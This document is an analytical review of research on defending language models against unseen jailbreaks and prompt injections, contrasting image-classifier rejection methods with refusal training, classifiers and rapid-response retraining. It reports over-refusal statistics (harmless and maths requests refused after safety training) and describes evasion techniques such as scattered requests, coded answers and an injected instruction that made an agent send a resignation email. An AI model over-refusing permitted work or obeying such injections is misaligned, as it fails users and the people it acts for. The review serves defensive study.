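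## Does teaching a model to reject the unfamiliar protect it from unseen attacks?

A model that declined everything unlike its training data could resist a new attack without having seen it. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) applies this idea to image classifiers. Stutz and colleagues trained on one kind of pixel change and reported much better protection against several kinds they had left out. This is the hardest image result to reconcile with the pattern.

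CCAT deals mainly with altered normal images, such as a stop sign changed so that the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The classifier succeeds if it rejects the altered sign, even without recovering the correct label, and fails if it accepts the sign with the wrong label.

### A target that fades with distance

Standard adversarial training tells the network to give every altered image within the budget its original label, with full confidence. CCAT asks for less confidence as the change grows. For an altered image x + δ with true class y, the target is

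$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,e_y+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here e_y gives 100% to the true class, 1/K gives every class an equal share, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel and ε is the budget. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the true label loses its weight. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which produces these targets for a classifier with ten classes:

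| Largest pixel change, as a share of the budget | Weight on the true label | Target for the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.599 | 63.9% |
| 10% | 0.349 | 41.4% |
| 20% | 0.107 | 19.7% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10.1% |
| 100% | 0 | 10.0% |

For changes that use at least half the budget, the target is practically the uniform output used in outlier exposure. Unlike the standard inner search, this one looks for the change that makes the network most confident in any wrong class, because the classifier will reject low-confidence wrong answers anyway. Half of each batch is unaltered images with their ordinary labels, so the network stays confident about those. After training, Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it labels correctly.

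### Why low confidence might extrapolate

If a stop sign gradually changes into a speed-limit sign, a confident label has to switch somewhere along the way to stay correct, and training on small changes does not teach the network where. A uniform output is reasonable at every point in between. Since the target is already uniform near the edge of the budget, training does not push the network to become confident again just beyond it.

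Stutz and colleagues illustrated this by blending a handwritten 2 into a 7. The CCAT network's confidence dropped quickly and stayed low until the image was close to the 7, whereas a network with standard adversarial training was confident throughout. They also proved that CCAT has an advantage in a toy problem with two inputs that are exactly ε apart and have different labels. If the first input makes up 30% of the data, standard adversarial training produces a classifier that is wrong at least 30% of the time, because it trains the network to give both labels at both points. CCAT only trains the network to give a uniform output at distance ε, so the best classifier makes no errors.

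The proof does not cover changes larger than ε, so it is still a hypothesis that networks learn to keep their confidence low beyond that limit. Hein and colleagues proved that this fails far enough from the data, but the low confidence only needs to extend as far as real images do.

### Results on attacks left out of training

The table compares CCAT with standard adversarial training on the three datasets. Both kinds of model were trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and both could reject images when their confidence was low. Each figure is the error rate on the test images that could pass the confidence threshold, based on the worst version of each image that any of several attacks found.

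| Attack | Digits: standard | Digits: CCAT | House numbers: standard | House numbers: CCAT | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per pixel, as in training | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Higher limit per pixel | 100.0% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Limit on Euclidean size | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Limit on the sum of changes | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
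| Limit on the number of pixels | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a narrow border | 73.7% | 0.2% | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

Standard adversarial training fits the pattern closely. Its error on digits rose from 1.7% to 100% when the limit on changes to each pixel went from 0.3 to 0.4. CCAT did better than standard adversarial training on every attack left out of training, often by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, it even beat a method trained on smaller changes of both the Euclidean and the sum type. That method's error on the larger versions was 88.5% and 68.6%, respectively, though it used a different network.

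CCAT's weakest result was an error of 92.4% on CIFAR-10, when the attack was allowed to change each pixel by more than in training. This is the most direct test of the extrapolation argument, since the changes are of the same kind as in training, only larger.

Stutz and colleagues also tested adversarial outliers that began as random noise. CCAT rejected all of them on all three datasets, while standard adversarial training accepted between 75% and 100%. Photographs of unfamiliar things would probably have been a harder test, as they were for ACET.

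The results for damage such as blur and compression are less clear. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, CCAT's error was 8.5%, compared with 16.2% for standard adversarial training. But their errors on undamaged images were already 6.7% and 15.5%, so the difference comes from CCAT's better ordinary accuracy. Damage did raise CCAT's error less than that of a classifier with no adversarial training, which went from 7.4% to 12.3%.

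### A stronger attack

Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack with many restarts. On images of house numbers, the best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, and all the runs combined produced 39.1%. Against standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. They concluded from the larger gap for CCAT that it is harder to break, but the gap could equally mean that their searches were missing successful changes.

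Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that the earlier searches had missed many successful attacks. Their attack also looks for high confidence in a wrong class, but it tries several step sizes. The table gives the share of images that a classifier both labelled correctly when unaltered and either labelled correctly or rejected when attacked. The original attack in the table is the main one from Stutz and colleagues' set.

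| Dataset and limit per pixel | CCAT, original attack | CCAT, stronger attack | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, as in training | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Digits, higher | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| House numbers, as in training | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| House numbers, higher | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, as in training | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, higher | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

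The new result matters most for house numbers, where it removes CCAT's apparent advantage at the higher limit. On CIFAR-10, it largely matches the 92.4% error that Stutz and colleagues already found with their full set of attacks. On digits, CCAT still protects most images from a larger change that defeats standard adversarial training completely.

CCAT's flat output, which should help it extrapolate, may also have made the original attack weaker than it could have been. The gradient gives a search little guidance where confidence hardly changes, but a different step size may carry the search across the flat region. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, suggest another weakness. CCAT calibrates the probability of the true class in training, but at test time it relies on the highest probability of any class, which may behave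 differently on images it misclassifies.

Chen and colleagues did not repeat the tests with limits on the Euclidean size of the change, the sum of the changes or the number of pixels changed. Their results therefore don't refute CCAT's best evidence of protection against new kinds of change, but that evidence comes from searches that did badly against CCAT when the limit applied to each pixel.

CCAT also has a weakness that its usual scores don't measure. Its target confidence falls so steeply as an image is altered that the network may reject the image after a tiny change. Chen and colleagues found that for 99.3% of test digits, CCAT rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, although it rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits. An attacker who wants a car to ignore a stop sign would need only such a change. Chen and colleagues therefore propose counting rejection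 as an error when the change is small. With the cutoff set at 5% of the largest change allowed in training, CCAT failed on every CIFAR-10 image, while standard adversarial training failed on about half.

### How much a reject option can add

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on what rejection can achieve for altered normal images. Suppose a classifier with a reject option handles every change of size up to ε to an image, either by rejecting the result or by labelling it correctly. Then a second classifier, without a reject option, can label every change up to ε/2 correctly:

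1. Run the first classifier on the altered image and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search for any image within ε/2 that it accepts.
3. Use the label of that image.

The search in the second step can always find an accepted image, because the original is within ε/2 of the input and the first classifier accepts it. Any other image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the first classifier labels that image correctly too. The second classifier may be far too slow to use, because the search would have to be exhaustive. But Tramèr argues that researchers do not know how to turn this kind of extra computation into robustness, so a detector that implies a classifier with record-breaking robustness deserves suspicion. Of 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied such a classifier.

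The same check can be applied to CCAT, which was not among the 14. CCAT's 62.3% on house numbers under the original attack implies a classifier that reaches 62.3% at half that limit. Chen and colleagues measured only 45.1% and 52.0% at that smaller limit for two adversarially trained classifiers without rejection, so the claim already looked doubtful. On digits, CCAT's surviving result implies a classifier that reaches 75.5% at a limit of 0.2, which is plausible because standard adversarial training reaches 84.7% even at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the original figure of 38.2% would have passed the check but was still too high, so passing is weak evidence that a figure is correct.

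Tramèr's proof requires a measure of distance between inputs that obeys the triangle inequality, as measures of pixel change do. Harmful prompts have no agreed measure of this kind, so the proof does not limit how much protection refusal could add for language models. The proof also assumes that each original input has a correct class, so it does not cover outliers, which a model should reject.

### Refusal as a fixed response

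Refusal could serve the same purpose in a language model as low confidence does in CCAT only if the model fell back on it whenever a prompt was unlike its training data. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that refusal training teaches models something narrower. They describe refusal as an "outlier mode", where the outlier is the model's response, not the user's prompt.

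In one experiment, two chat models replied to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless instructions but more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. For Llama-3-8B, half of the replies to harmful instructions began the same way.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt, or a safe reply written for that prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also produced them for harmful prompts it had not trained on. It matched the individual replies much less closely, partly because the measure compares wording, and a model can reply well to a new prompt without using the same words as the reference reply.

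A comparison of gradients supported the same conclusion. On four harmful prompts, the gradient had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for another fixed string and 7.3 for individual replies. A large gradient means that training has to change the model a lot to produce the target. Four prompts are a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not separate the effects of a reply's length and content.

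These experiments suggest that the model learns to connect a signal of harm with a constant output, regardless of the output's content. CCAT's uniform target is also constant, so a constant output is not a weakness in itself. But CCAT's network tends towards its constant output unless it has evidence of a class, whereas a chat model refuses only when it has evidence of harm. If a new attack hides the harm, the model answers by default.

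Zhang and colleagues mainly studied whether safety survives later training, so they did not test unseen attacks. They trained three models on fixed refusals or on explanations of why each request was harmful, and then on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer before and after the second round of training.

| Model | Fixed refusals: before | Fixed refusals: after | Explanations: before | Explanations: after |
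|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models trained on explanations gave fewer harmful answers at both stages, but their rates did not always rise less between the two. Qwen's rate rose by 30 points after training on explanations and by 26 after training on fixed refusals, so it ended lower with explanations because it had started lower. Training on replies that depend on the content of the request might also work better against disguised requests, but that would need a separate test with attacks left out of training.

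In a seminar talk, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) describes ordinary refusal training on 47 jailbreak prompts, followed by a test on 2,999 others at varying distances from them in the model's embeddings. Wang uses distance only in the test, so the method isn't the language version of CCAT that the title suggests. In CCAT, distance determines what the network learns to output. Wang's design could measure how quickly refusal declines with distance, though 47 prompts are far fewer than a developer would use.

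### Refusal triggers

Refusing unfamiliar prompts by default would turn away too many people. Suppose 1,000 prompts are unlike anything in the training data and ten of them are harmful. An assistant that refused all 1,000 would stop the ten harmful ones but also reject 990 legitimate requests.

Refusal training already causes some over-refusal, even without teaching the model to reject the unfamiliar. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the harmless parts of harmful training examples, which they call refusal triggers. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video has a dishonest aim, but it also contains "create a video" and "can you help me". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to refuse when it sees the harmless parts alone.

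To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from each training request, then reword the harmless result at three levels, each less like the original than the last. The table gives the share of these harmless requests refused by a version of Llama-3-8B that had almost no tendency to refuse before this training. In training, refusals of harmful requests had either all the weight or a fifth of it, with the other four fifths going to ordinary harmless requests.

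| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals at one-fifth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, level 1 | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Reworded, level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Reworded, level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusal therefore spread well beyond the training requests, but it also extended to harmless requests with similar subjects and wording, and it weakened as the wording became less similar. In CCAT, by contrast, rejection becomes more likely as an image moves away from the normal data. A model with refusal training tends to go back to answering as requests become less like the harmful examples, so it may answer an unfamiliar harmful request and refuse a harmless one on a familiar subject.

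In a further test on Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had hidden activations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did. This fits the account but is only a correlation. The account also doesn't easily explain why, in Xue and colleagues' own results, the Llama-3 model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems after training with about 22,000 general harmless examples. Those problems have little in common with requests for fake testimonials, so the model seems to have learned a general tendency to refuse as well as specific triggers.

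Both problems shrank when Xue and colleagues replaced the general examples with 248 harmless requests made from the triggers. Refusals of mathematics problems fell to 1.0%. On OR-Bench's harder set, whose requests sound harmful but are harmless, refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, still far above the 16.8% before safety training. The model also answered harmful requests somewhat more often, and the attack success rate across three test sets rose from 0–1.4% to 2.1–8.0%.

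Training on harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones probably makes the model rely on the harmful part of a request. That should help it recognise the same harm in new wording, but it doesn't train the model to refuse when it fails to detect the harm. A model that refuses more harmless requests may also look more robust to new attacks than it is, as in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

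A separate detector such as T3 could still treat unfamiliar prompts as suspect, but similar detectors have done much worse on harmless inputs from new sources, where rejecting by default is most damaging.

### Saying "I don't know"

Abstention is closer to CCAT's uniform output than refusal is, and a mistaken abstention does less harm when the model would probably have been wrong. For example, if a model has never encountered a rare medicine, declining to give a dose is better than inventing one.

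Even here, an unfamiliar question isn't necessarily unanswerable. A model can add two numbers that have never appeared together in its training data. Familiar questions can also be unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues' question about a dog's dose is ordinary, but the model should notice that the dog's weight is missing. Low confidence on unfamiliar input might catch the rare medicine, but it would not catch the missing weight or a false premise, such as in a question about the second marriage of someone who married once.

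A model trained to abstain on one of these kinds of question may therefore learn nothing about the others. A fair test would leave a whole kind out of training, for example by training on questions with missing information and testing on questions with false premises. It would also count how many answerable questions the model declines. Testing only on new questions of the same kind would be like testing an outlier detector on new outliers from its training source. The refusal-trigger results also suggest that if every training question about a dog's dose ends in abstention, the model may learn to abstain on veterinary questions. Pairing each of these questions with an answered version that includes the dog's weight would make the missing weight the only difference between the two questions.

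Abstention training teaches a model to decline questions when it lacks the information to answer them. It would do little against jailbreaks, which usually request information the model already has.

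## Can broader or faster training keep up with new attacks?

An assistant cannot refuse everything unfamiliar, so developers need other ways to handle new attacks. They can train on so many kinds of attack that a new one will probably resemble something in the training data, or they can retrain quickly after a new attack appears.

### New attacks as combinations of old ones

Broad training works best if new attacks mostly reuse old techniques. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that most new attacks recombine techniques from earlier ones. They analysed 32 attack papers from a two-year period and used an automated procedure to extract the "skills" in each attack. A skill might be giving the model a role to play or switching to another language. The procedure then compressed the skills into a smaller set, called a dictionary, and language models wrote a description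 of each entry.

In the usual form of dictionary learning, a list of numbers a represents each item, and the dictionary approximates it as

$$a\;\approx\;\sum_k w_k\,d_k$$

where d_k is an entry and w_k is its weight. The description is sparse if most of the weights are zero. An attack that combines role-play, a foreign language and a long conversation would need three non-zero weights. Dabas and colleagues found that a few earlier skills were enough to describe unseen attacks, and that the descriptions kept improving as the dictionary covered more skills.

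Part of that improvement may be automatic. Adding an entry to an existing dictionary never makes the best available description worse, because the new entry can always have a weight of zero. A useful comparison would be a dictionary of the same size built from harmless prompts, which might also describe some attacks fairly well.

Describing an attack as a combination of known skills is also much easier than resisting it. Fifty skills form 19,600 combinations of three, and a model that resists each skill separately may fail when an attacker combines them. For example, ATOM's house-number detector resisted pixel attacks and image damage separately but not together.

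Dabas and colleagues address this problem with adversarial skill compositional training (ASCoT), which trains the model on many combinations of skills instead of on separate attacks. They report that it substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while over-refusal stayed low. This result is better evidence than the dictionary because it measures the model's behavior. They also found that covering more skills mattered more than adding data, much as the variety of outliers mattered more than their number in outlier exposure.

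ASCoT should help most with attacks that the dictionary describes well. If an attack used known skills for most of its wording but succeeded because of one new trick, the dictionary would still seem to explain most of it. Results on attacks that the dictionary describes poorly would therefore be the most informative.

Records of real jailbreaks also suggest that many new attacks resemble old ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, so it still caught most later ones. However, people wrote all the attacks, each for a single turn of conversation, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. They also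 selected part of the sample using votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, so popular jailbreaks could recur and make change look slower than it was.

### Attacks generated from written rules

Developers can also generate a broad training set themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with written rules about what to allow and what to block. In the paper's chemistry example, the rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but block explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds.

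Programs translated and paraphrased this text and disguised it using known jailbreak techniques, singly and in combination. Another model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented further attacks. The rules broadened the range of subjects, Q, and the disguises broadened the range of changes, Ω. Anthropic used the results to train two classifiers separate from the assistant. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the assistant writes it and can stop the answer partway.

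In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained the assistant itself on successful attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. This was part of the reason they chose separate classifiers. They give no figures for the result, but it matches the pattern reported for image classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues' main automated test used a version of the classifiers for chemical weapons. It included 5,681 jailbreak attempts made with techniques absent from the augmented training data, some entirely new and some designed to get past classifiers. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. All the attempts concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, which the rules covered, so the test included new techniques but no new subjects. Sharma and colleagues also set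 the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the result somewhat overstates how well the classifiers handle new techniques.

The classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A version covering all four kinds of weapon wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

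People also attacked an earlier prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a subject area. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance is weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist attacks.

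### What the rule-based classifiers missed

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that had got past Anthropic's 2025 design. One scatters a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text and has the model put it back together. The other makes the model answer in coded or figurative language, which can hide the harm from a classifier that sees only the answer.

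Both attacks used familiar techniques. Participants in the 2025 test had already tried splitting up requests and encoding text, and Sharma and colleagues had trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. A dictionary of skills would probably have described the new attacks well, but classifiers trained on a broad mixture of such techniques still missed them.

Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by giving the existing prompt classifier the answer together with the prompt, rather than by training on the new attacks. This exchange classifier, as they call it, recognises coded language more easily. To save computation, a later system used a smaller model to select suspicious exchanges for the main classifier. The final system made this selection with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses the assistant's activations.

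The table gives Anthropic's results for the four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions about these weapons.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
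| Small model, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to support that ranking. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of no more than one. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. This is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, but the comparison is rough because the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

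No participant found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in that much detail. No participant managed this with the third system either, but experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme had therefore missed attacks that more determined people could find.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from retrained classifiers and different thresholds rather than the new design.

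### Retraining on a few examples

When a new attack does get through, developers can try to block it before many people use it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed judging defences by how well they adapt after an attack succeeds. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences, including circuit breakers, within hours of release. Their most effective method worked as follows:

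1. Collect one successful example of each attack strategy.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Train a separate filter on these attacks and on harmless prompts, so that it blocks the attacks before they reach the assistant.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six strategies and three assistants. The attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for new attempts with the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions, which might use a different code or add deliberate misspellings. The test therefore measured whether the repair covered close variants of known attacks, and it did not include a strategy held out from the repair.

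The fast repair worked because it, too, used broad training data, in the form of generated attacks. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered strategies. With 1,000 generated attacks per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. A simpler defence that searched prompts for fixed text patterns did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its protection on the altered ones than the filter did.

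Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues had set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was. They measured the rate on WildChat, a collection of real conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples. They acknowledge that the filter may have adapted to that collection, so refusals of harmless requests could rise more for other users.

Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels after the first month. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This works while attacks change gradually. If the detector mistakes a completely new attack for a harmless request, it is then retrained on that wrong label.

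Piet and colleagues built a monitor to find such attacks. It separates the disguise in a prompt from the request and tries the disguise on other harmful requests. If a model then gives harmful answers, the disguise is probably a jailbreak. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks even when it was allowed to flag 1% of harmless requests, but it caught some attacks of unfamiliar kinds, including GCG and AutoDAN, that the detector had missed.

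Outlier detection can also trigger the retraining. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that treats unfamiliar jailbreaks as outliers and learns from them. Existing filters blocked as few as 12% of attacks they had not been trained on. *AdaptiveGuard* reports that its filter recognised 96% of unfamiliar attacks as outliers and blocked all of them after a median of two updates. After these updates, its F1 score on familiar inputs was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard retrained the same way.

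Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that such a trigger can miss harmful requests that look like ordinary traffic, and that the requests it misses never enter the training data. Their own system, which updates a filter sold by Sangfor, looks for new disguises (Ω) and new subjects (Q). To find new subjects, it measures how far the meaning of each conversation is from the training data and sends a group of unusual conversations to human reviewers once the group has at least 30 members.

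After a reviewer confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, the harmless half includes innocent requests in the same style, so that the filter does not learn to block the style itself. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless half consists of legitimate questions on that subject. Xue and colleagues similarly built harmless requests from refusal triggers.

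According to Sangfor's figures, the system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. It resolved 14 of 15 new threats in two months without people taking over. The retraining targeted those threats, so the figures measure how fast Sangfor can fix a known gap, not how well the fixed filter resists the next attack.

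### Repeated training against prompt injection

Google DeepMind trained Gemini to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the most detailed results for a developer that trained its main model on attacks it had found. Google DeepMind used prompt injections to try to make Gemini send private information to an attacker through one of Gemini's tools, then trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks that succeeded.

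The training data included attacks through the email tool but not through the calendar tool. The table gives Google DeepMind's own measurements of the success rates of attacks that tried to obtain a passport number. Gemini 2.0 had no defence against prompt injection. The researchers ran new searches for attacks against each model.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
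|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 points for both tools, so the protection carried over to a tool left out of training. The size of the drop varied widely between attacks. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email but only five for the calendar. TAP and Actor-Critic write natural language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of tokens. Gemini 2.5 resisted those strings almost completely, and several open models had likewise resisted GCG's strings better than PAIR's rewordings.

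All three attack methods had also supplied training data, so the experiment tested the model on a tool left out of training but not on a new type of attack. Google DeepMind says that training may give some protection against unknown attacks but that nobody can measure how much. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and the researchers think this may have made it more vulnerable to natural-language attacks, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions.

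Testing only with old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was. The researchers took 1,799 prompts with attacks found on Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but 18% on Gemini 2.5, where a new search reached 94.6%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that new searches for fooling images kept succeeding through 14 retrainings.

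Google DeepMind reports no noticeable loss of general ability and cites Gemini 2.5's high rank on a public leaderboard. A leaderboard of general answers would not show how often the model wrongly ignores legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to do what a colleague's email asks. Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information helped more than the training did. With the warning, TAP's success with the calendar tool fell to 10.8% on the untrained Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers caution that such a warning may interfere when a user does want to share private information.

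OpenAI follows a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read pages and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful attacks. The model can try an attack on a simulated agent, then revise the attack after reading the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI then trains the real agent on the attacks that work and uses them to improve its other safeguards.

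The attacking model found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had described, and OpenAI responded by training a new agent for all Atlas users. Finding attacks before outsiders do could remove much of the delay in defending against them. OpenAI explains how this cycle works, but its effectiveness is unclear because OpenAI doesn't report success rates before and after training, results on held-out attacks, or how many legitimate tasks the agent refuses.

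### Delay and severity

The value of a fast repair depends on how much harm an attack does before the repair takes effect. If attackers succeed r times a day and each success does an amount of harm s, the total before the repair is

$$H = s\,r\,(T_{\text{find}}+T_{\text{fix}})$$

where T_find is the time developers need to notice the attack and T_fix is the time they need to block it. Suppose they take three days to notice it. Cutting the repair from 65 hours to 20, roughly the middle of Sangfor's two ranges, reduces the total delay from 137 hours to 92, or by about a third. Had they noticed the attack at once, the same improvement would have cut the delay by more than two-thirds.

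If attackers can modify the attack, the harm also continues after a repair, at a lower rate. After Peng and colleagues' repair, altered versions of the attack succeeded about 6% as often as before. If attackers kept trying equally often, they would do as much harm in about 16 days after the repair as in one day before it.

The formula assumes that harm accumulates in small amounts, as when a model sometimes writes insults. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can do great damage. In OpenAI's demonstration, a hidden instruction made the agent email a user's resignation to the user's chief executive, and retraining the agent afterward would not undo that. A system like Sangfor's, which waits for 30 similar conversations, would respond too late to an attack that needs to work only once.

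Some serious harms require many successful answers, which gives developers more time. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker needs detailed help with every step of a long process and has a 60% chance of getting it at each step. The chance of getting help with all of ten steps is 0.6%. But the model assumes that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because an attack that works for one question works for most of the others. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests of the 2025 design, four attacks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work each. Someone with such an attack could ask every question in one sitting, before developers finished even a one-day repair.

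Some attacks do less harm than their success rate suggests because they make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 ordinary science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

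Developers also need to see an attack before they can fix the weakness it exploits. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best when most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. Someone planning serious harm has reason to keep an attack secret and use it rarely, which leaves few examples to find. Fast repair therefore helps most against common attacks that each do little harm, and least against rare, severe ones. It also works only on models the developer still controls, since a company cannot replace copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.
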